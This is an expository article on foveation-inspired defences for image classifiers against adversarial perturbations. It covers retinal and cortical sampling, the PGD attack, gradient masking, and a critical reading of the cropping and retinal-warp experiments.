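# Foveation, Retinal Sampling and Log-Polar Transforms as Defences Against Adversarial Images

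## How the eye samples a scene, and how a defence is tested

Foveation means processing an image at high fidelity near one chosen point and at lower fidelity away from it. The human eye does this, resolving fine detail only around the point at which it looks and recording the rest of the scene more and more coarsely. It moves to a new point several times a second. An ordinary image classifier instead processes a whole grid of equally spaced pixels in one pass. An attacker can turn such a classifier's correct answer into a confident mistake by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice, a weakness that people do not appear to share. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial image.

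Since 2015 several research groups have connected these two facts and built features of the eye into classifiers as a defence. Some designs crop the image around a point, some resample it more densely there, some blur the surroundings, and some take several looks at different places. Most include a sampling transform, a function that takes the original image and a fixation point (the location at which the eye or model looks) and returns the image that the classifier receives. The designs copy different parts of the visual system, so some anatomy helps to tell them apart. Judging them also takes some knowledge of how researchers attack classifiers, because almost any defence looks good against a weak attack.

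### From the retina to the visual cortex

Eccentricity is the distance from the fixation point. Vision scientists measure it in degrees of visual angle, while designers of image models often use pixels. The fovea is the small central region of sharp vision and the periphery is everything around it, although no clear edge separates the two. In their review *Peripheral vision and pattern recognition*, Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner (2011) place the boundary at an eccentricity of 2°.

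Cones, the receptors that serve daylight vision, are packed most densely at the centre of the fovea. Neighbouring cones there are about 27 seconds of arc apart (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), which almost exactly matches the finest detail the eye's optics let through, according to Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. Peak density varies considerably between people. The participants with normal vision in *The relationship between retinal cone density and cortical magnification in human albinism* had between 84,730 and 165,080 cones per square millimetre at the peak, with a mean of 126,370. Density drops quickly away from the peak. Legras, Gaudric and Woog (2018), in *Distribution of cone density, spacing and arrangement in adult healthy retinas*, imaged the eyes of 109 people and found an average of 28,884 cones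 per square millimetre at 2° and 15,843 at 6°.

Away from the centre of gaze, the cells that carry the retina's output thin out faster than the cones do. *Asymmetries around the visual field* (Kupers, Benson and colleagues, 2022) compares the two using published measurements. Cone density falls about 3.5-fold within the central degree and another tenfold between 1° and 20°. Over the same 1° to 20° range, the density of midget ganglion cells, the most numerous output cells, falls 80-fold. At the centre of gaze each cone has its own pair of midget cells, while in the far periphery dozens of cones can share a single ganglion cell.

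The signals then travel to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process them. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and the map has a very uneven scale. The cortical magnification factor M expresses that scale as the millimetres of cortex that serve one degree of the visual field. Its usual formula is

M(E) = M₀ / (1 + E/E₂)

where E is the eccentricity, M₀ the magnification at the centre of gaze, and E₂ the eccentricity at which magnification has dropped to half of M₀. Strasburger and colleagues list values from several laboratories. Those of Horton and Hoyt, who worked from patients with brain lesions, are M₀ = 23.07 mm per degree and E₂ = 0.75°. With these numbers a degree at the centre of gaze occupies about 23 mm of cortex, and a degree at an eccentricity of 10° occupies 23.07 / (1 + 10/0.75), or 1.6 mm. The other human estimates in the review that use this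 formula put the value at 10° between 1.4 and 1.8 mm, so the curve does not depend much on the choice of laboratory. Kupers and colleagues also found that brain scans of 163 people closely matched the lesion-based curve.

Acuity follows a similar pattern. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, ten adults judged, at each of four eccentricities, small figures with a gap in them, and the experimenters recorded the gap size at which performance reached a fixed level. The table lists these thresholds, the magnification calculated from the formula with Horton and Hoyt's values, and, in the last column, the product of the two.

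| Eccentricity | Threshold gap (minutes of arc) | Magnification (mm per degree) | Width of the gap on the cortex (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 2.32 | 5.3 | 0.21 |
| 5° | 3.68 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| 10° | 6.95 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 15° | 11.36 | 1.1 | 0.21 |

The gap grows almost fivefold, but its width on the cortex stays near 0.2 mm. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the thresholds and the magnification values come from different people and different methods. No single scale suits every task, either. In the figures that Strasburger and colleagues collected, the E₂ that describes the decline of performance is around 0.7° for judging whether two line segments are aligned and about 2.6° for resolving a grating. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* cautions that peripheral resolution declines only moderately, and that textbook pictures exaggerate the loss when they heavily blur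 the edge of the scene. Some of the image models also exaggerate it this way.

Each stage of the visual system therefore offers a different gradient to copy. Between 1° and 20°, cone density falls tenfold, ganglion cell density 80-fold, and the cortical area per square degree, by the formula above, about 140-fold. Vuyyuru and colleagues tuned their sampling transform to the cones. *FOVI* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2026), a foveated front end for vision networks, starts from cortical magnification in the form 1/(r + a), where r is eccentricity and a smaller a means stronger foveation. Summing this function outward from the fixation point gives a logarithm, which is the origin of log-polar mapping. Both designs treat all directions from the fixation point alike, although Kupers and colleagues found that V1 magnification at 3.5° is about 52% higher along the horizontal than along the vertical.

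Blauch and colleagues estimate that if V1 gave the entire visual field as much space as it gives the centre, its long axis would be about 1.2 metres, some 25 times its actual length. They also estimate that if V1 kept its actual size and worked at peak resolution throughout, the field of view would shrink to 3°. Foveation is usually explained as a way to save resources, so any robustness to adversarial images would be a side effect.

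Receptive field size also changes with eccentricity. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus affects its response. Brain scanners cannot isolate single neurons, so researchers fit a population receptive field to each small block of tissue. Wandell and Winawer (2015), in *Computational neuroimaging and population receptive fields*, report that these fields grow with eccentricity in every cortical map, at rates that differ between maps, and that they are smallest in V1 and much larger in later areas. *Comparing different stimulus configurations for population receptive field mapping in human fMRI* reports sizes from about 0.7° to 2.8° in V1 and from 1.1° to 5.8° in V3, two maps further on, measured as the standard deviation of a fitted bell curve.

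Much of this growth follows from the uneven sampling. Wandell and Winawer note that the patch of V1 that responds to a single point of light stays at roughly 3.5 mm from the fovea out to nearby eccentricities, declining only slightly. A fixed patch of cortex covers more of the visual field where the map is more compressed. Similarly, when Blauch and colleagues sampled images for an artificial network with strong foveation and applied filters of constant size, the receptive fields within each layer grew roughly in proportion to eccentricity. With nearly uniform sampling, the dependence on eccentricity disappeared. A designer can thus get larger peripheral receptive fields from the sampling transform, or build them in separately by processing crops of several sizes.

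The eye makes up for its narrow region of sharp vision by making fast jumps, called saccades, that carry the fovea from one place to the next. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* gives the standard figures of about three saccades a second, each lasting 20 to 50 milliseconds and reaching up to 500° per second, with pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. The brain largely suppresses visual processing during the jump, so useful information arrives only in the pauses. In image models, the counterpart of a pause is a glimpse, the portion or foveated version of the image that the model processes at one fixation point. A model that takes several glimpses must combine them, for instance by averaging its class scores across them.

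### Perturbations and budgets

An attack on a classifier adds a perturbation δ to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel x + δ while keeping δ small. A norm measures the size of δ by reducing all the pixel changes to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have.

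These norms permit different kinds of tampering. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by no more than ε. An L2 or L1 budget limits the overall size of the perturbation, which the attacker can spread thinly across the image or concentrate mostly in one place. Budgets in different norms are also on different scales, so ε is meaningful only when its norm is stated. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a perturbation that moves every one of them by 4/255 has an L∞ norm of 0.016, an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L1 norm of about 2,361.

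Papers on foveation sometimes state L∞ budgets as decimals, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and sometimes in steps of the 0-to-255 scale that computers use to store images.

| Budget as a decimal | In steps of 1/255 | Where it is usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3/255 | |
| 0.01 | 2.6/255 | |
| 0.0157 | 4/255 | standard test on ImageNet |
| 0.02 | 5.1/255 | |
| 0.0314 | 8/255 | standard test on CIFAR-10 |

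ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 a collection of tiny pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.

Changes this small can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier computed its score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε would change each value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the score would shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each of the 150,528 contributions is negligible, but they all move the score in the same direction. For very small changes to the input, deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same argument to apply.

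### How the attacks work

For a deep network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel must move to increase the network's error. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats the update

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip( xᵢ + λ · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label y, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, and λ sets the step size. Clip then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version of this attack, with λ equal to ε. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and scales the total perturbation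 down to length ε whenever it is longer.

The strength of a PGD attack depends on its settings. Vuyyuru and colleagues mostly ran five steps of size ε/3, so three steps can reach the edge of the perturbation budget and two remain for moving along it. This is a weak attack by today's standards, but they also ran some experiments with up to 1,000 steps. A later variant, APGD, adjusts its step size as it runs, which removes one way to misconfigure the attack.

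Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another, hoping that both make the same mistakes. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test.

Foveated models can resist transfer attacks much better than adaptive ones. If an attacker computes a perturbation on an ordinary network and the defender then passes the image through a sampling transform that stretches the centre and compresses the rest, the transform distorts the perturbation. The attack may well fail, but this reveals little about how the model would fare against an attacker who expected the transform. For a fixed fixation point, most sampling transforms only pick pixels or take weighted averages of them, which amounts to multiplying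 the image by a matrix A. The attacker recovers the gradient for the original pixels by multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose of A, which software does automatically. Vuyyuru and colleagues always propagated the gradient fully through their mechanisms. The attack is harder when the model picks its fixation points at random, because one gradient then reflects only one draw. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many draws.

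### Gradient masking and the yardstick

Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Images that the model gets wrong without an attack count as failures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. The measured figure is an upper limit on the model's real robustness, because a better attack may find adversarial images that the first one missed.

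Gradient masking is the main reason this figure can be misleading. A model's gradients are masked when they point the attack in useless directions even though adversarial images exist nearby. Rounding steps, random choices and saturated functions with almost zero gradients can all cause this, whether or not the designer intended it. Many published defences have failed for this reason once someone attacked them properly, and evaluators now look for a few warning signs.

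One sign that a test has overestimated robustness is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, the gradients it follows are misleading. A transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack either, because the white-box attacker has more information. Nor should random noise within the budget cause mistakes on images where PGD found none. Evaluators also raise the budget until a working attack must succeed. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so if accuracy levels off above chance, the attack algorithm has failed and the result is not evidence of robustness. If accuracy keeps dropping as the attack takes more steps or restarts from new points, the earlier figure came from an unfinished attack. A model that passes all these checks may still be vulnerable to a better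 adaptive attack.

New defences are usually compared with adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack such as PGD has just altered. Vuyyuru and colleagues list its drawbacks as extra computation and a tendency to protect best against the attack used in training, and they cite a loss of about 7.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. But its gains have held up under strong attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of attacks, the best adversarially trained ImageNet models had reached a robust accuracy of roughly 60% by 2024 at a perturbation limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), and the current record is at least that high. A foveated model that does well at 0.005 has been tested at less than a third of that limit.

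### Two versions of the hypothesis

There are two explanations of how foveation could protect a classifier, and papers do not always distinguish them. According to the signal-removal explanation, coarse sampling of the periphery discards the fine, pixel-to-pixel patterns that adversarial perturbations often consist of. According to the feature-learning explanation, the benefit arises during training. A network that rarely sees fine detail, and sees it in a different place each time, has to rely on coarser features such as overall shape, which small pixel changes disturb less.

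Signal removal is weak against smooth perturbations. If the transform replaces a block of k neighbouring pixels with their average, a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε cancels out, but one that adds +ε to every pixel shifts the average by the full ε. Both fit the same L∞ budget. Averaging does weaken the uniform perturbation under an L2 budget, because a budget of ε spread evenly over the block shifts the average by only ε/√k. An attacker who knows the transform can therefore switch to smooth perturbations, or concentrate on the area around the fixation point, where the transform removes nothing and may even enlarge the image.

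The two versions also predict different results. If foveation protects a network only by removing signal, placing a sampling transform in front of a network trained on ordinary images should help, but most of that benefit should disappear once the attacker computes gradients through the transform. If foveation changes what a network learns, some of the protection should remain under that adaptive attack, and a network trained on ordinary images should lack that remaining protection.

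People seem robust to small perturbations, but this alone cannot show whether retinal sampling is the reason, because human brains differ from image classifiers in many other ways. Vuyyuru and colleagues also mention that earlier researchers used a model of retinal sampling to help construct adversarial images that lowered the accuracy of people with limited viewing time.

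## Cropping around a fixation point

The simplest sampling transform is a crop, which keeps a rectangle around the fixation point, discards the rest of the image, and usually enlarges the rectangle to the size the classifier expects. A crop imitates the eye's choice of where to look but not its coarse peripheral vision. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) nevertheless calls it foveation, and reports that it almost completely undid the adversarial perturbations tested. This result depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the crop. A short calculation shows why, and it also applies to the more elaborate sampling transforms.

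### A linear score behind a sampling transform

The weighted-sum account of adversarial images comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image x has the score w·x, where w is the list of weights, so a perturbation δ adds w·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε (an L∞ limit), the best attack is δ = ε·sign(w) or its negative, which moves the score by ε‖w‖₁. This equals εmn for n pixels with an average absolute weight of m. In the paper, this attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s.

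Now put a sampling transform A in front of the classifier. For a fixed fixation point A is a matrix, and the score of the attacked image splits into two parts:

w·A(x + δ) = w·Ax + w·Aδ

The clean image contributes w·Ax to the score after the transform, and the attack contributes w·Aδ. A transform works as a defence if it roughly preserves the clean score and shrinks the attack's contribution. Since w·Aδ equals (Aᵀw)·δ, the effective weights on the original pixels are Aᵀw. An attacker who does not know about A chooses δ to suit w instead. An attacker who knows the effective weights chooses δ to suit them and, under an L∞ limit of ε, moves the score by ε‖Aᵀw‖₁.

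An invented example with four pixels illustrates the difference. Suppose the transform copies the second pixel over the third, so that A(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₂, x₄), and the weights are w = (1, −1, 2, 1). Without the transform, the attacker uses δ = ε(1, −1, 1, 1) and raises the score by (1 + 1 + 2 + 1)ε = 5ε. If the defender passes the same perturbation through A, it becomes ε(1, −1, −1, 1). The third pixel now lowers the score by 2ε, so the score rises by only (1 + 1 − 2 + 1)ε = ε, and the defence seems to have removed four fifths of the attack's effect.

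An attacker who expects the transform uses the effective weights Aᵀw = (1, 1, 0, 1). The second pixel has an effective weight of 1 because it feeds two places, with weights −1 and 2, and the third has an effective weight of 0 because it feeds nothing. This attacker moves the score by 3ε. The transform itself therefore accounts for half of the reduction from 5ε to 1ε, and the other half depends on the attacker not expecting the transform.

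Even the real half depends on the weights. If w is (1, 1, 2, 1) instead, the two weights behind the copied pixel have the same sign. The effective weights become (1, 3, 0, 1), and the score moves by 5ε with or without the transform. Under L2 and L1 budgets, the transform now lets an attack move the score further. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to a first approximation, an L∞ attack moves the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, an L2 attack by ε times its L2 norm, and an L1 attack by ε times its largest absolute entry. The weights in the example correspond to the gradient in this rule.

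| Weights w | Budget | No transform | Same perturbation, passed through A | Attacker who knows A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 1) | L∞ | 5ε | 1ε | 3ε |
| | L2 | 2.65ε | 0.38ε | 1.73ε |
| | L1 | 2ε | 0 | 1ε |
| (1, 1, 2, 1) | L∞ | 5ε | 5ε | 5ε |
| | L2 | 2.65ε | 1.89ε | 3.32ε |
| | L1 | 2ε | 0 | 3ε |

The last row is the most extreme. An attacker with an L1 budget who ignores the transform puts all of it on the third pixel, which has the largest weight. The transform then discards that pixel, so a test with this attack would show perfect protection. An attacker who knows the transform puts the budget on the second pixel instead and moves the score by 3ε, 50% more than is possible against the undefended classifier.

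Some of this holds for any transform whose output pixels are copies or weighted averages of input pixels, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the classifier's weights w stay fixed, such a transform A cannot make ‖Aᵀw‖₁ larger than ‖w‖₁, so it cannot strengthen an L∞ attack. It weakens the attack only where it merges weights of opposite sign or, in a network, gradients of opposite sign. There is no such guarantee for the other norms. If the transform copies one pixel k times and the classifier's weights on the copies have the same sign, that pixel becomes up to √k times more useful to an L2 attacker than the k separate pixels were together, and up to k times more useful to an L1 attacker than any one of them. Enlarging a crop from 112 to 224 pixels wide has this effect, because each original pixel spreads over about four, and an L2 attack on the crop could become up to twice as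 strong.

The comparison holds the weights w fixed, as they would be if the transform were added to an already trained network. Training the network with the transform in place would change w, in a direction that can't be predicted from this calculation.

### Two hypotheses about cropping

Luo and colleagues took three well-known image classifiers from 2012 to 2015, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, already trained on ImageNet, and tested them on its 50,000 validation photographs. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. This gives higher figures than counting only the network's first choice.

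They used two attacks. BFGS, named after the optimisation algorithm it uses, searches for a perturbation with a small L1 norm that pushes the right label out of the top five. Sign takes the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. They then scaled each perturbation to the smallest multiple that still caused an error, which they call the minimum perturbation. Its size differs from image to image. BFGS concentrated its changes on the object in the photograph, while Sign spread them over the whole picture.

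Before testing any crops, Luo and colleagues examined whether the networks were linear. If a network's score were a weighted sum, the score of a perturbed photograph would equal the score of the photograph plus the score of the perturbation alone. But when they tested the perturbation alone, its score was unrelated to the change it caused when added to the photograph. They proposed a narrower hypothesis, that a network behaves linearly for small changes to the parts of an image that contain an object it recognises, but may behave nonlinearly elsewhere. They attributed this to the networks' rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Where an object keeps many of these units active, they pass on small changes unaltered.

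To check this, they estimated the network's score at the minimum perturbation by assuming that the score changes along a straight line, and averaging the scores for the clean image and for the image under twice that perturbation. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the plain weighted sum. This is a lenient test, because it examines one point on one short line, and the rival prediction required the network to give a meaningful score to a picture of noise. A masking experiment supports the claim about location more directly. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's bounding box, accuracy fell about as far as under the full perturbation. When they kept only the part outside the box, accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher.

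Later evidence on linearity is mixed. A network of rectified linear units consists of many linear pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a method to find every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to the next. They concluded that networks violate the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage from attacks in their experiments. These findings can both be true, because a path may cross many pieces whose slopes differ only slightly. The calculation with w and A is therefore a good guide to which attacks will work, but a rougher guide to how large their effects will be.

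Luo and colleagues' second hypothesis is about the crop itself. During training, a network sees objects in many positions and at many sizes, so it still recognises an object after a crop has moved and enlarged it. They proposed that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations, which look nothing like objects. In the notation above, w·Ax stays close to w·x while w·Aδ falls well below w·δ. They measured both changes for each correctly classified image and found that cropping reduced the perturbation's contribution more than it altered the clean image's score.

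Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights. If a crop completely scrambled the signs of the perturbation, and the weights were all of similar size, the typical shift in the score would fall from εmn to roughly εm√n. For a 224 by 224 image in three colours, that is a factor of nearly 400. Luo and colleagues measured far smaller reductions, so a good part of the perturbation evidently survives being moved and enlarged.

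### Accuracy after the crop

Luo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the rectangle. The object crop follows the bounding box that a human annotator drew around the target, and if there are several boxes, the network averages its scores over them. This works in an experiment, but a working system would not have such a box for a new photograph. The saliency crops need no annotator because a separate model predicts which places in the image would attract a viewer's eye. The network then averages its scores over three crops around those places. Luo and colleagues observed that the perturbations hardly changed the saliency maps, but these perturbations were designed only to spoil recognition, and an attacker can also target the map.

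They also tried ten crops, taken from the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image. Image classifiers of the time often used these crops to raise their accuracy. Each crop discards about 21% of the picture. A variant uses three of the ten, chosen at random, for a fair comparison with the three saliency crops.

Here is the top-5 accuracy in per cent under the BFGS minimum perturbation, with the attack computed for the whole image.

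| Input to the network | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no attack | 78.4 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Whole image, attacked | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Object crop of the attacked image | 78.0 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| Saliency crops of the attacked image | 70.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |

AlexNet's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 0.5% under attack and returns to 78.0% with the object crop. Luo and colleagues describe accuracy after cropping as almost the same as accuracy without the attack, which is fair for AlexNet in this table but less so for other results. Under the Sign attack, the object crop brings VGG back only to 68.6%, about 17 points below its accuracy on clean images.

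Comparison with the whole clean image also overstates how well the crop counters the attack, because removing background clutter improves accuracy even without an attack. On clean images, the object crop raises accuracy to 81.9% for AlexNet, 89.4% for GoogLeNet and 91.2% for VGG. Compared with those figures, the BFGS perturbation still lowers accuracy by 4 to 9 points after the crop. However, removing clutter accounts for only 2 to 6 points, so it cannot explain the whole recovery.

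A more serious weakness is the use of minimum perturbations, which push an image just across the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose the clean score exceeds the threshold for a correct answer by 10 units. The minimum perturbation then lowers the score by barely more than 10, and a transform that weakened the perturbation by a tenth without changing the clean score would restore the correct label. A crop that weakens the perturbation only slightly could therefore produce the recovery from 0.5% to 78%. An attacker whose budget allows a larger change has no reason to stop at the boundary.

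Luo and colleagues addressed this by also fixing the size of the perturbation for all images. After inspecting a few hundred examples by eye, they judged that perturbations usually became visible at an average change of about 15 steps per pixel, evidently on the 0-to-255 scale. They put the gain from cropping at 30 to 40 points for perturbations that viewers could not see or could barely see. They give detailed figures for a change of 5.3 steps, or about 0.021 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is the average change per pixel for BFGS and the largest change to any pixel for Sign. Under BFGS, the object and saliency crops gained 37 to 44 points at this size, and three random crops gained 19 to 33. AlexNet, for example, rose from 11.7% to 54.0% with the object crop, still far below the 81.9% it reaches on clean object crops.

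They also measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to fool the network again after the crop. In the text they report an increase of about 5 times for BFGS and 5 to 8 times for Sign, but the factors in their table run from 8 to 26 for BFGS and from 3 to 6 for Sign. The table includes only images that the network classified correctly both before and after the crop, so it leaves out images in which the crop itself caused an error. On either set of numbers, the crop weakens an attack computed for the whole image.

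### When the attacker expects the crop

In all the results so far, the attacker did not know about the crop. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2016) state in the abstract of the paper's final version, a memo of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, that accuracy recovers even if the attacker takes a foveation into account. The experiment behind this claim has two steps.

In the first step, Luo and colleagues cropped each photograph to its object and computed the minimum BFGS perturbation for that crop. Accuracy fell again, to 1.8% for AlexNet, 2.8% for GoogLeNet and 3.1% for VGG. A classifier that always receives the object crop is therefore about as easy to fool as one that receives the whole image. Luo and colleagues state that adversarial perturbations exist for a network that already uses foveations.

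In the second step they gave the network a different view from the one the attacker had prepared for. They either shifted the crop slightly, so that it lost part of the object and took in about 12% of background, or pasted the perturbed crop back into the full photograph. With one randomly chosen shift, accuracy returned to 76.8% for AlexNet, 83.3% for GoogLeNet and 81.5% for VGG. Pasting the crop back gave 75.1%, 84.2% and 78.1%. The claim in the abstract is therefore true only in the sense that the attacker took one foveation into account and the defender used another.

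The crop itself contributes little, which is clearer from the figures at a fixed perturbation size. These are again top-5 accuracies in per cent, for BFGS perturbations that change each pixel by 5.3 steps on average.

| Image that the attacker prepared for | Image that the network received | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole image | 11.7 | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Whole image | Object crop | 54.0 | 59.7 | 51.8 |
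| Object crop | Object crop | 10.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Object crop | One shifted crop | 33.0 | 43.9 | 31.9 |

Against an attacker who expects it, the object crop changes accuracy by between −1 and +3 points compared with no crop. Under the Sign attack, the crop raises accuracy by 5 to 8 points, some of which must come from removing clutter. These numbers may slightly understate the protection, because the attacker altered the crop's pixels directly rather than through the enlargement. Even so, nearly the whole gain of about 40 points disappears, as the signal-removal explanation predicts. The networks were trained before any images were cropped for the experiment, so cropping could not have changed the features they learned.

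A shift the attacker did not foresee still helps at this perturbation size, but it raises accuracy by only 15 to 25 points under BFGS. Under the minimum perturbation, accuracy recovered from about 2% to 77%. Averaging over all ten shifts is only slightly better than using a single one, raising AlexNet's accuracy from 33.0% to 36.3%.

Luo and colleagues saw the ability to change crops as an advantage over adversarial training. They argued that an attacker can compute new perturbations for a retrained network. The defender cannot retrain it again at the moment of use, but can easily switch to another crop. Their argument holds only if the defender always moves last. A deployed system follows some rule for choosing its crops, and an attacker who learns the rule can prepare for every crop it might produce. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva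 and colleagues (2018) reject defences that rely on this kind of secrecy and call for tests against adaptive attackers.

Averaging over a fixed set of crops does not prevent the attack. If the score is linear, averaging it over crops A₁ to A_K gives the same result as applying a single transform, the mean of the K matrices, so the attacker can target the effective weights of that mean as before. The attack may weaken where the crops assign opposite weights to the same pixel, but the ten standard crops overlap heavily, since each covers 79% of the image. Choosing one crop at random makes the attack harder, because the attacker must find a perturbation that works for most of the possible crops. Athalye and colleagues showed that such perturbations exist for much larger changes of view, using 3D-printed objects that networks misclassify from many angles. Luo and colleagues computed their perturbations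 for the whole image or for the object crop, but never for several crops together.

The attacks were also weak by later standards. Sign takes a single gradient step, and Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage using one-step attacks to evaluate a defence. On ImageNet, with perturbations that were at most slightly visible, both attacks still left the undefended networks with 10 to 20% accuracy. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists cropping as a viable way to reduce the effect of these two attacks, but adds that foveation "is yet to demonstrate its effectiveness against more powerful attacks".

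Luo and colleagues suggested that combining several fixations might work better than using a single crop. They also wondered whether human robustness comes partly from the retina's lower resolution away from the point of gaze, which suppresses the background. Their experiments could not test this because a crop removes the surroundings completely and keeps the rest at a uniform resolution.

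## Sampling the image more densely at the fixation point

A retinal warp keeps the surroundings that a crop throws away. It resamples the whole image so that the area around the fixation point fills more of the classifier's input and the periphery less, as in a fish-eye photograph. Vuyyuru and colleagues trained networks on warped images and then attacked them with gradients computed through the warp, so their results are better evidence of real robustness than those of the cropping experiments. The warp clearly improved robustness to very small perturbations but gave almost no improvement at the sizes researchers normally use.

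### From cone density to a warped image

The warp comes from a neuroscience experiment. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a neural network to design images that would push chosen sites in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway, beyond their natural activity levels. A patent application on the same work, *Software And Methods For Controlling Neural Responses In Deep Brain Regions* (Dicarlo, Bashivan and Kar, 2020), derives the warp step by step and reports that applying it to the network's input images improved predictions of V4 activity by about 3 to 8%.

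For each pixel of the warped image, the program calculates the distance r′ and the angle from the fixation point. It keeps the angle, converts r′ into a distance r = g(r′) in the original image, and copies the pixel at that position. Every pixel of the warped image therefore gets a value, and the warped image can be as large as the original.

The function g depends on cone density ρ, which Dicarlo and colleagues assume to fall exponentially with distance in the warped image:

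ρ(r′) = e^(−a·r′)

They relate density to the distance d between neighbouring cones by ρ = 1/(πd²), so d = e^(a·r′/2)/√π. The constant a follows from the ratio of the density at the fovea to the density at the edge of the image. In the monkey experiments the images reached an eccentricity of 4°, where the team took cone density to be a tenth of its peak. The warped image had a radius of 150 pixels, which gives a = ln(10)/150, or about 0.015. Adding up the distances d from the fixation point outwards gives the position in the original image:

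g(r′) = (b/√π) · (e^(a·r′/2) − 1) / (e^(a/2) − 1)

The factor b scales the result so that the edge of the warped image lands on the edge of the original. The table gives results for the tenfold ratio and two images of equal size. Distances are fractions of the distance from the fixation point to the edge. The last column gives the spacing, in original-image pixels, between the positions of neighbouring warped pixels along a line outwards from the fixation point.

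| Distance in the warped image | Distance in the original image | Step in the original (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.68 |

At the fixation point, samples are about half a pixel apart in both directions, so each original pixel fills about 3.5 pixels of the warped image. About 60% of the way to the edge, the warp stops repeating pixels and starts skipping them, and at the edge it skips roughly two in five. Sampling density drops about sixfold from the fixation point to the edge, less than the intended tenfold, because the formula spaces samples correctly along each line from the fixation point but not around the circles centred on it.

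The step also grows linearly with distance in the original image, so the inverse of g is a logarithm, as it is for cortical magnification. But the warp is much gentler than the map in V1. Its step doubles about 46% of the way to the edge, or at 1.9° in the monkey experiments, whereas cortical magnification halves at 0.75° by Horton and Hoyt's estimate.

### The four models

Vuyyuru and colleagues moved the centre of this warp to an arbitrary fixation point and compared four models, all based on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The standard model takes the full image of 320 by 320 pixels. The coarse model takes crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so it represents the cropping defence. The retinal model warps the full image around the fixation point without changing its size.

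The cortical model copies the range of receptive field sizes in V1 instead of the density of cones. It takes four square crops around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 by 40 with Gaussian smoothing. The smallest crop keeps its full detail, while each pixel of the largest covers a block of 36 original pixels. Each crop goes through its own small ResNet, and a final layer combines the four outputs. Vuyyuru and colleagues sized these networks so that together they use about as much computation as a single standard network. They also trained each network to predict the label on its own, so that the final layer could not rely on one scale.

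During training, the coarse, retinal and cortical models use a new random fixation point each time. During testing, they use five fixed points, one at the centre and one towards each corner, and average the class scores. The retinal model's four outer points lie 80 pixels from the centre both horizontally and vertically, halfway to the edges.

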